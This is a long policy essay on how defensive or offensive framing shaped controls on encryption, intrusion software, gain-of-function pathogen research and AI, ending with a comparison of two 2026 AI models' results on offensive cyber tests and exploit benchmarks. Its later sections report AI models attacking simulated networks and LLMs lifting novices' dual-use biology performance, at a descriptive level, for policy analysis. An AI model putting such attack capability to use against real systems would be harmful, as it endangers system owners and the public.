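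### Bernstein and the end of most controls

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, went to court claiming a constitutional right to publish an encryption program online without a licence. His case depended on treating encryption as speech. Clinton's memo had said that officials would treat source code as a product, because of what it could do rather than any information it conveyed.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in August 1997 that the encryption regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before publishing, but suspended her order during the appeal. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the rules were "a prepublication licensing scheme". On 16 September Vice President Al Gore announced that the government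 would relax them. Two weeks later, the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the May opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the new regulations gave the government grounds to have the case declared moot.

After the regulations came into force on 14 January 2000, key length no longer mattered much. Companies could export widely sold retail products after a single review, which officials were supposed to finish within 30 days. People who posted open-source encryption only had to notify the government. The rules for other products depended mainly on the customer and were stricter for foreign governments and for equipment that protected large communications networks. They therefore preserved the NSA's access to its most important targets.

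| Change in the US rule | Time since the White House's two-sided statement of April 1993 | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 1996: Commerce takes over most encryption, but officials still review each case | 3 years 7 months | The National Research Council report, the first bills in Congress and Bernstein's lawsuit |
| September 1998: freer export of products with keys of up to 56 bits | 5 years 5 months | Customers abroad already wanted 128-bit keys |
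| January 2000: key length largely stops mattering | 6 years 9 months | A bill on its way to the House floor, the 1999 Bernstein ruling and Gore's presidential campaign |
| July 2000: no licence needed for the European Union and several other countries | 7 years 3 months | European governments had ended similar controls in June |

People had described encryption as protective for many years before each rule change, so that description can't explain the timing. Pressure from Congress better explains the main reform. In 1999 a bill to limit the president's control over encryption exports had passed five committees and was about to reach the House floor. The administration relaxed the rules itself, which satisfied much of the demand and let it keep the power to change them again. Gore also wanted support from Silicon Valley, which disliked the controls.

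The Bernstein ruling also fits the timing of the 1999 announcement, and it may explain the lenient treatment of open-source software. It explains less well why the government freed ordinary commercial products, which didn't depend on a right to publish source code. Foreign competition best explains the July 2000 change, because the administration acted within weeks of the European decision and extended the same treatment to the same countries.

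The spread of encryption software, which nobody could recall, put slower pressure on the export controls. PGP was circulating in the early 1990s, so it can't explain a reform in 2000 by itself, but every free program that spread abroad made the controls less useful. Open-source projects weakened the controls further, because foreign programmers could add encryption to an operating system that left the United States without it. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and its makers had little reason to include strong encryption if they couldn't export it.

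Online commerce was also growing. Only 2% of Americans used the internet in 1993, according to figures that Schulze cites, and the market that officials talked about protecting was small then but large by 2000. The same words could have persuaded more people simply because they had become more accurate. The protective description may still have been necessary, since members of Congress needed a public reason to support the industry's bill, which its sponsors named Security and Freedom through Encryption. But companies with sales at stake had a strong incentive to provide that reason.

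### "Going dark"

People never stopped describing encryption as a threat. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he quietly gave up. The rules stayed as they were even though fear of terrorism had rarely been higher. Diffie and Landau point out that the government already knew about the terrorist threat when it loosened the rules in 2000.

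Police later emphasised the evidence they were losing. The NSA used the phrase "going dark" in the late 1970s to describe losing readable communications, and the FBI's director, James Comey, used it in October 2014 after Apple began encrypting iPhones by default. Schulze compared 22 documents about Clipper with 42 about the later dispute. Officials made much the same case in both, although drug traffickers were prominent in the 1990s and terrorists and child molesters in the 2010s. Their critics changed emphasis more. They mentioned economic damage 21 times in the Clipper documents and once in the later ones, where they said more about hackers and data theft. Schulze does not claim that these counts apply to other debates.

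In leaked messages from 2015, intelligence officials complained that Congress was hostile to their position, but suggested that this could change "in the event of a terrorist attack". The San Bernardino shooting that December led to a dispute between the FBI and Apple over a locked iPhone. Polls on the dispute gave conflicting results, and it faded after the FBI found another way into the phone in March 2016. Officials had a prepared description and the kind of event they thought would help them, but they did not get the general access they wanted.

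### How a spyware control caught defenders

The argument about hacking tools began with human rights. During the Arab Spring, activists learned that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how Britain and France responded by negotiating two additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists in 2013, one covering systems for monitoring internet traffic and another concerning "intrusion software". Wassenaar's members agree on the lists but write and enforce their own export rules.

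The agreement defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or alters a program's normal path so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Governments would control the products that create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

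According to an article in Just Security, negotiators said they wanted to stop sales of products such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police, and to leave researchers free to exchange exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in). The article accepted that this was the intention but expressed doubt that the text achieved it. Someone who tests a company's security may also use a tool that delivers and controls intrusion software, and the definition gave no clear way to distinguish that tool from a product like FinFisher.

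Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, gave examples from everyday defensive work. Engineers patch, monitor and debug software with Microsoft's Detours library, which changes the normal path of a running program. BlackICE, an early personal firewall for Windows, installed itself in a similar way. Researchers also generate exploits automatically to find which flaws are dangerous enough to repair first. Bratus and colleagues supported the effort to protect dissidents, but argued that the definition of intrusion software confused a technique with one of its uses. They suggested controlling software that secretly sends data out of a computer without informed permission.

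The wording could also miss real attacks. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, point out that attackers can exploit many flaws without supplying any outside instructions. The control was both too broad and too narrow, which suggests that its drafters' description of the technology was poor as well as alarming.

### The American draft

The US Commerce Department published its version of the controls in the Federal Register in May 2015, as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada. The department said the controls would cover products for penetration testing and proprietary research on software flaws, and that it would normally refuse licences for products that supported zero-day attacks. It also asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research or their ability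 to protect networks.

Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a German company's software. The researcher will often write an exploit to prove the flaw is real, then send it to the company with an explanation. According to Hinck, the draft could have required a licence before the researcher sent that exploit abroad, or even gave it to a foreign colleague in the same office. In the race with fast searchers, waiting a week for a licence on top of the three days needed for a patch would raise the attackers' chance of getting through from 51% to 75%.

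Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the US negotiators, described similar problems in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. Defenders in several countries sometimes need to share an attacker's control software while they shut down a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The original wording would have required licences to share it. Moussouris argued that paperwork could also have delayed the response to the WannaCry worm by days or weeks.

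The department received almost 300 comments. Many argued that the definitions covered too much, that licences would burden legitimate security work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015) argued that governments could discourage researchers without using their new power. Officials tried to clarify the draft with 32 answers to common questions, but the answers led to more objections, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*.

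The department withdrew the draft. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote in a letter quoted by Carnegie Endowment (2016) that the United States had proposed eliminating the control on technology for developing intrusion software. The other members did not accept narrower wording that December, but they agreed to more modest changes a year later. WannaCry spread in May 2017, between the two meetings, and may have made the problem easier to explain, though the members may also have agreed because the request was smaller.

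| Objection to the draft | Eventual change |
|---|---|
| It covered too many ordinary security products. | In 2017 Wassenaar's members limited the main entries to products designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and excluded basic software updates. |
| It would obstruct research and emergency work. | In 2017 they exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. |
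| It would require too many licences. | In 2021 the United States created an exception for exports to most destinations. |

### The final rule

The Commerce Department adopted the revised controls in October 2021. *Information Security Controls* (2021), published in the Federal Register, describes a new licence exception that depends on the destination, the user and the purpose. Exporters face tighter limits on sales to governments in certain countries. They also face limits on sales to private customers in a smaller group of countries, except for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. An exporter can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission.

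The final condition separates a penetration test from a break-in much better than a description of the code could, because the owner has agreed to the test. Bratus and colleagues had also based their alternative on permission. However, the condition makes exporters responsible for finding out what their customers intend.

Twelve people or organisations commented on the 2021 rule. Some said the exemptions were still too narrow, because researchers exchange information to prevent incidents as well as to respond to them. In the Federal Register (2022), the department answered that much of this work needed no licence, and it declined to widen the exemptions. It also kept a requirement that can oblige companies to check whether a foreign researcher is acting for a government. Using 2020 figures for related products, it estimated that 120 of 980 shipments, or about 12%, would need a licence.

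The drop from almost 300 comments to 12 suggests that the changes dealt with most of the objections. Some critics may also have lost interest after six years, and commenters had less time to reply.

### A new description or better information?

Officials described the purpose of the controls in much the same way throughout. Campaigners had wanted to stop companies from helping governments spy on dissidents, and BIS titled its 2021 press release *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens*. The rule was tighter than existing US law, which had not included the new controls, but much looser than the 2015 draft. Defenders had won most of their argument, though the headline did not reflect this.

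Information about defenders' work explains the revisions better than a change in officials' attitude toward hacking tools does. The exemptions name particular activities, such as disclosing a vulnerability, and the department said it returned to the negotiations because of the comments and criticism from Congress, companies and researchers. Officials also kept the control and rewrote it clause by clause, which they would have had little reason to do if they had merely come to view hacking tools more favourably.

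The 2013 agreement also had an entry on internet monitoring, which came from the same concern about surveillance and which the department put in the same 2015 draft. This entry covered only systems that had every listed function and worked on a network of roughly national scale, so few defensive products met the definition. It attracted far fewer comments, and Wassenaar's members did not need to add exemptions for defenders. The two entries had similar public justifications but very different histories, which suggests that the overlap with defensive work mattered more than the justification. They also affected different industries, however, so lobbying could explain part of the difference.

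American officials seem to have responded to detailed evidence only after influential people demanded that they look at it. Bratus and colleagues published their examples seven months before the American draft, but the draft still covered penetration testing and vulnerability research. The Commerce Department changed course after security companies such as Symantec and FireEye, digital rights groups and a House committee criticised the draft. Most other Wassenaar members had already adopted the 2013 wording without a comparable reversal.

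The information also cannot be completely separated from its framing. "Legitimate cybersecurity research" is a favourable description, and companies chose examples in which a licence would obviously do harm. They were changing what officials knew as well as how they saw it, which Cacciatore and colleagues argue is true of emphasis in general. Still, officials would not have known from a slogan about protecting the internet to exempt an exploit sent to a software maker, without someone explaining why the researcher was sending it.

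### What two famous disputes can show

People remember these disputes partly because companies and campaigners fought the controls and won concessions. Suppose governments impose 200 controls on security technology, and opponents campaign against 100 of them by presenting them as restrictions on protective tools. Governments later relax 20 of those 100 and 20 of the other 100, so the campaigns made no difference. Historians who study only the 20 relaxations that followed a campaign will still find that the defensive framing came first every time.

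The two disputes are not fully independent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took part in both, and Bratus and colleagues cited the encryption controls as a warning about the newer controls on hacking tools. Both disputes also concerned technology that large American companies wanted to sell. A control on a technology with few commercial users might survive even if the case for the technology's defensive value were just as good.

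The White House described encryption as protective in 1993 but kept strict controls for years, so an official defensive description does not reliably bring quick relaxation. Commerce officials continued to describe intrusion tools as dangerous while they added exemptions, so an offensive description does not always prevent relaxation. Two cases cannot show how often either pattern occurs, which would take a larger sample. Wassenaar's members have revised their lists every year since 1996, and researchers could take every entry added over a decade, including uncontested ones, and record how governments described it, how many defenders used it and whether the rule later changed.

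## The record on pathogen research and AI in biology

Research on dangerous pathogens has few commercial users, so industry lobbying has shaped its history much less than that of encryption and hacking tools. Governments pay for most of the work, and scientists have been its main defenders. Critics worry about both deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents. Since 2011 the United States has tried withholding results, pausing funding, reviewing projects one at a time and, most recently, banning federal money for some of them.

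### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. In 2011 two teams created versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread among humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*.

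The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2012), in *Science versus Spin*, traced how Fouchier's public description of the work changed. At a conference in Malta in September 2011, Fouchier reportedly said that the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu, and *New Scientist* reported that it had killed ferrets in separate cages. In November he told a reporter that the virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". His medical centre wrote on its website that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought", which nobody had tested.

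In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, announced the recommendation. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board also asked the authors to explain the goals and possible health benefits more clearly and to describe their safety measures. The board therefore wanted to change the papers' emphasis as well as their content.

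The government began work on a secure system for sharing the details with researchers who needed them, which would have been a form of trusted access. The editor of *Science* was surprised that no system already existed, and the board was still asking for one in March.

Kawaoka kept quiet until January 2012, when he revealed that his virus had not killed any ferrets (CIDRAP, *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal*, 2012). The board had nevertheless treated his paper the same way as Fouchier's, which suggests that its members were responding more to the manuscripts than to Fouchier's alarming interviews.

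Fouchier gave a much calmer account at a public panel on 29 February. CIDRAP's *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012) quotes him as saying that his data suggested the virus "spreads poorly", and that it did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. He blamed the press for the misunderstanding. But Michael Imperiale, a board member, said the original manuscript had led the board to believe that airborne infection was lethal.

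Sandman suspected that Fouchier had first wanted attention and later wanted to calm people down, but acknowledged that this was an inference. But Fouchier had already played down one danger the day after NIH announced the recommendation, when he said that recreating the virus would take highly skilled people, a large team and specialised facilities, according to *Killer flu virus threat over-hyped* (2011). This was about how hard the virus would be to make, so it did not contradict what he had said about how dangerous it was.

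### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification.

| Change by the second vote | New information or new wording? |
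|---|---|
| Fouchier said that airborne infection had not killed ferrets and that the virus spread less easily than the 2009 pandemic flu. | Both. Anthony Fauci of NIH described a mixture of new data and clarified old data. |
| The board received unpublished findings about H5N1 in nature and a classified security briefing. | New information, which outsiders could not check |
| The revised papers explained better how the results could help flu surveillance. | Mostly new wording, though the board thought the findings from nature supported it |
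| The government had just introduced a policy for reviewing this kind of research. | Neither, but it may have reassured the board |

New information probably explains more of the reversal than new wording. The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus both highly harmful and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared as harmful as the natural strain, and that his paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They still voted to publish Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less harmful strains. If a more favourable description of flu research had persuaded the board, the two papers should have received similar votes.

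However, the clarification about the ferrets may not have been decisive. Seven board members commented publicly after Fouchier's panel, and according to Sandman, nearly all stressed that they were still just as worried about publication. The majority also feared that other countries would accuse the United States of withholding information that could protect public health. If Imperiale was right about the original manuscript, some of the later "new information" was a correction, and a clearer first draft might have led to a different recommendation in December.

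NIH director Francis Collins and the health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. In a statement quoted by *The Scientist*, Collins cited the information's "clear value". *Science* published Fouchier's paper in June, and his medical centre removed the claim about human spread from its website around the same time.

Sandman also noticed that experts' answers to unrelated technical questions tended to match their views on publication. Those who wanted to publish tended to think that ferrets were a poor guide to human flu and that a flu strain that reappeared in 1977 had not escaped from a laboratory. Opponents tended to believe the reverse. Sandman gave no count, but the pattern suggests that many experts chose a policy before they chose how to describe the danger.

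### From review to prohibition

In biology, "gain of function" can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) put the phrase in quotation marks in March 2012, when it asked for guidance on experiments that made animal viruses more harmful or changed how they spread. The phrase later became the usual name for the whole controversy.

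Fear of an attack and fear of an accident lead to different remedies. Withholding a paper might hinder a terrorist, but it doesn't protect laboratory workers from infection. In the summer of 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that a mistake might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. That October, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The remedy had changed along with the danger officials emphasised, as theories of the policy process would predict. But the accidents also gave officials new information, so the change in emphasis may not by itself explain the pause.

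| Date | Official name for the research | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Dual use research of concern | Federal agencies review work on 15 pathogens and toxins |
| 2014 | Gain-of-function research | Pause in funding for some work on three kinds of virus |
| 2017 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Case-by-case review, which replaces the pause |
| 2024 | Dual use research of concern, and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | A single, broader review system |
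| May 2025 | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Suspension or termination of funding |
| July 2026 | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Ban on federal funding, with review of borderline projects |

When officials ended the pause in 2017, their guidance replaced the phrase "gain of function" with a more technical name and explicitly exempted two kinds of defensive work, surveillance and vaccine production.

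The White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, issued on 5 May 2025, is the closest thing to a real-world test of how a label affects policy. It lists seven outcomes that can make research "dangerous", including making a pathogen more harmful or a vaccine less effective. The 2012 policy had listed the same seven almost word for word as signs of "dual use research of concern". An experiment on the list that needed a review under the 2012 policy could lose its funding under the 2025 order.

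The order was also broader than the earlier policy, which applied to 15 agents. It could apply to any infectious agent or toxin if the research might have "significant societal consequences". Between the two, there had been a pandemic that many people suspected had started in a laboratory. Reason (2025) notes that arguments about the origins of COVID-19 had polarised discussion of a danger that was once a mainstream concern. In the order's opening section, the new administration also accused its predecessor of "recklessness". It had probably decided to end the funding before anyone chose the word "dangerous", so the word may have expressed the decision more than it caused it.

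### Applying the word "dangerous"

Once the label was part of a legal definition, it affected what research NIH would support. Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research (*Implementation Update*, 2025). No other federal agency had issued guidance by 9 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). In June NIH (2025) announced that it would terminate some foreign projects and suspend other work that met the definition.

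NIH leaders asked staff at its infectious disease institute to list every project that might qualify as dangerous gain-of-function (dGOF) research. The staff identified the projects, then removed those they did not consider dangerous. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH said the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" and that its principal deputy director had ordered them to submit the full list.

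The broad reading of the definition affected research with an obvious protective purpose. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Officials had flagged 12 of them under the part of the definition that covers resistance to treatment. Many of the projects aimed to find new targets for drugs and vaccines. An NIH letter listed another 172 awards for possible suspension, though it was unclear how many concerned tuberculosis.

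The order required a permanent policy within 120 days, by early September 2025, but officials missed that deadline by more than ten months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends "potential" cases to an independent review board. It does not ban the development of essential medical products, and it allows reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to them against the possible harm. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. The earlier suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place.

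The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected to the label as well as the rules. ASM (2026) argued that the government was now treating as "dangerous" some research that scientists had done in compliance with existing safety requirements. The society warned that broad definitions would weaken preparation for outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, called for investment in safer facilities and training instead of a ban.

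Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, was also unsure about the wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him saying that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". His objection is harder to dismiss as self-interest than ASM's, because many ASM members do this kind of research.

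ASM's case in 2026 resembled the one that most of the NSABB had accepted in 2012, namely that the research could help with surveillance and vaccines. The failure of ASM's case suggests that whether a defensive description succeeds depends heavily on who is in office and on recent events. A whole category of experiments may also have been harder to defend than two papers whose authors could answer questions.

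Officials sometimes changed their wording to match a policy. In January 2026 NIH leaders wrote that the infectious disease institute would concentrate on diseases that Americans currently face. Staff were later told to delete "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget supported work on emerging diseases and similar threats. Because leaders had announced the new priorities before the wording changed, any later cuts to that work would not show that the change in wording caused them.

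Two proposals treat accidents as a serious danger without calling for an end to pathogen research. In August 2026, NIH proposed a biosafety policy that would cover all biological hazards but reduce paperwork for low-risk work (*Request for Comment*, 2026). *Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik, 2026) introduces an analysis by Nishant Sirohi, who argues that political theatre over individual scientists is bad for biosecurity and that cross-border research needs global oversight.

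### Forty thousand molecules

An early result about AI and weapons came from chemistry. In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their software normally helps chemists look for medicines. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. They had prepared the exercise for a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons, and they presented it as a warning to others in drug discovery.

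The number was memorable, and *The Verge* used it in a headline about possible new chemical weapons. But nobody made the molecules, and the toxicity figures were predictions. Making a chemical weapon also takes ingredients, equipment and skill, and information about several nerve agents was already public. The paper showed that software for finding medicines could also search for poisons, but it did not measure how much this would help someone make a weapon.

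It is hard to trace a particular rule to the paper. The 2023 executive order mentioned chemical and biological weapons but did not cite the paper, and its rules for "dual-use" models mainly concerned large general-purpose ones. CFG wrote in 2024 that there was still little evidence that such models significantly increased dual-use risks. The US government had therefore applied the label and related reporting requirements to these models before researchers had much evidence of uplift from them.

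### What novices can do with a model

In February 2026, two studies provided better evidence by comparing novices who had large language models (LLMs) with novices who had only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions and wrote code on a computer. The study reports that those with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate, and that statistically adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

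Those figures do not quite agree, since 17% is about 3.4 times 5%, not 4.16 times. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since the study gives its margin of error as one. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives 4.16 to 19, or an accuracy of about 18%. Taken literally, "4.16 times more accurate" would mean about 21%.

Equivalence framing could make the change look even larger or smaller. Novices with LLMs gave more than three times as many correct answers as those without, but the share of wrong answers fell only from 95% to 83%. Writers can also choose which of the study's individual tests to emphasize.

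| Test | Average score with the internet only | Average score with LLMs | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 5% | 28% | 23 | 5.4 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10% | 41% | 31 | 4.0 |
| One coding task | 17% | 78% | 61 | 4.7 |

The virology questions show the largest effect as a ratio but the smallest in percentage points. A press officer looking for an alarming headline could use the ratio for virology or the percentage-point effect for coding. In the same study, novices with LLMs often came close to human experts or beat them. This result sounds more worrying than "wrong 83% of the time", although both describe the same participants.

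The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), describes the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind, in which novices had to work in a real laboratory. LLMs did not increase the share of participants who completed the work during the study, but further analysis suggested that they helped people start tasks and make more progress on them. Participants who used the models more did not do better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because videos demonstrate manual technique better than text does.

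| Accurate headline | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes novices several times better at biology questions | Novices with the internet | Correct answers |
| Novices with AI still get most biology questions wrong | A perfect score | Correct answers |
| AI does not help novices finish laboratory work | Novices with the internet | Completion |
| AI helps novices get further in the laboratory | Novices with the internet | Progress |

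Completion is probably the best of these outcomes for judging whether a novice could produce something dangerous, because doing most of a procedure may be useless without the last step. Progress still matters, since someone outside a trial could keep going after its deadline, but the analysis of progress was exploratory and so is weaker evidence than the result on completion. The finding on completion may no longer hold, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and newer ones are considerably more capable.

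Internet access is the right baseline for measuring uplift here, and it should include videos, since participants found YouTube so helpful.

The choice of participants in both studies also favours an offensive interpretation. Novices stand in for people who want a weapon but lack training, but they could equally represent new staff at a public health laboratory, for whom the same gains would be beneficial. To measure help for defenders directly, researchers would need to recruit people who develop vaccines or investigate outbreaks, and test whether an LLM makes them faster or more accurate.

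### Why protection gets less attention

Knowing how a virus could become more dangerous does not provide a vaccine against it, whereas finding a software flaw shows maintainers what to repair. Medicines also take far longer to reach people than patches do. In 2012, the six NSABB dissenters argued similarly that surveillance systems were poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread, and that publishing the mutations was therefore unlikely to bring the full benefits soon.

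Beneficial uses of AI also take longer to show results in biology than in software. A software company can run a model on its own code and announce hundreds of repairs in a month, but a vaccine developer may need years of trials to show that AI protected anyone. A test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon can produce a score in an afternoon.

Some AI research in biology is defensive. In 2023 Nicole Thadani and colleagues published EVEscape, a model that predicts which mutations could help a virus avoid people's immune defences. Its predictions can help vaccine makers prepare and health agencies decide which new variants to watch. In 2025 Kyle Swanson and colleagues described a group of AI agents that designed 92 nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against the virus that causes COVID-19. In laboratory tests, two of the nanobodies showed promising binding to newer variants.

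These are real advances, but neither study measured protection in patients. A nanobody that binds to a virus may still fail as a treatment, just as a novice who answers a virology question may still fail in the laboratory. A fair comparison would measure attack and defence at a similar stage, rather than compare a finished weapon with a promising protein, as some press coverage does.

AI disease surveillance had a well-known test at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 30 December 2019, the automated system HealthMap issued an alert about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, but rated its seriousness only three out of five. About half an hour later, the human editors of ProMED, an outbreak reporting service, published a more detailed notice, according to a 2020 Associated Press report. The defensive headline that AI detected COVID-19 early is accurate, but the improvement over existing methods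 was small. AI has advanced greatly since then, so this case is weak evidence of what surveillance systems could do now.

Defensive framing seems weaker in biology partly because protection is slower and harder to demonstrate, and partly because few tests are designed to measure it. Neither reason implies the benefits are small. EVEscape also overlaps with the list of "dangerous" outcomes, since a virus that evades immunity could make a vaccine less effective.

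The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns is involved. Scientists could therefore make predictions with EVEscape freely, but they might need a review, or lose federal funding, if they proposed to create the viruses. The policy does set up a group to monitor AI in biology, though Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that it does not call for an outright ban on using AI in hazardous projects. The February study had already reported large gains for novices on computer tasks. Officials still did not restrict the software in this policy despite those alarming figures, perhaps because they considered the laboratory a better place to intervene or left AI models to other rules.

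## Two similar models presented differently in spring 2026

In spring 2026, two American companies launched models that got similar scores on a British government hacking test. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, warned that such models could do severe damage in the wrong hands, and did not release it to the public. Just over two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying customers and described its security skills mainly as help for defenders. The pair looks like a flawed natural experiment on framing. The models' capabilities were roughly equal, but the models and companies differed in other ways, and by late June the US government was limiting OpenAI's next model too.

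### What the British tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

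The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on expert-level tasks 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, though both completed about 22 steps on average.

Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The percentages fit a set of 21 tasks attempted five times each, which would mean 75 successes out of 105 for GPT-5.5 and 72 for Mythos Preview. Ten attempts at a network attack are even less informative. If two models each had a 25% chance of success per attempt, their totals after ten attempts would still differ about 79% of the time.

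The published figures for each model also varied by more than the gap between the models.

| Publication in 2026 | Mythos Preview, expert tasks | GPT-5.5, expert tasks | Mythos Preview, full network attack | GPT-5.5, full network attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's first post on Mythos Preview, April | 73% | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| OpenAI's system card, April | – | 66.7% | – | 1 of 10 |
| AISI's comparison, around the end of April | 68.6% | 71.4% | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
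| AISI's later test, May | – | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

OpenAI reported the 66.7% with a margin of plus or minus 15.9 points. The May result for Mythos Preview came from a newer checkpoint, a version the developer saved later in the model's development. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before. Even the difference between six successes and three on The Last Ones could be luck, since two models with the same 45% success rate would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

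The networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that they had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but they could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. OpenAI had already run a test closer to a well-defended network, in which the model was temporarily locked out if it triggered too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, while two earlier OpenAI models never did.

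These tests measured only attack, so a model could repair every flaw on the network and score nothing. Defensive tests were scarce elsewhere too. The research organisation Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks that June, and only one explicitly focused on defence.

### Later evidence that the models differed

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) suggests that the models were less alike than they first seemed. It combined a collection of benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly. According to Epoch, the models had seemed more alike because some people compared GPT-5.5 with an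 early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and because several of the older benchmarks were too easy to separate the two.

Harder tests of exploit writing separated models more clearly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview used 21 of the flaws to run code of its choice. Only one other model managed this, with two flaws, and it needed special software around it. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results.

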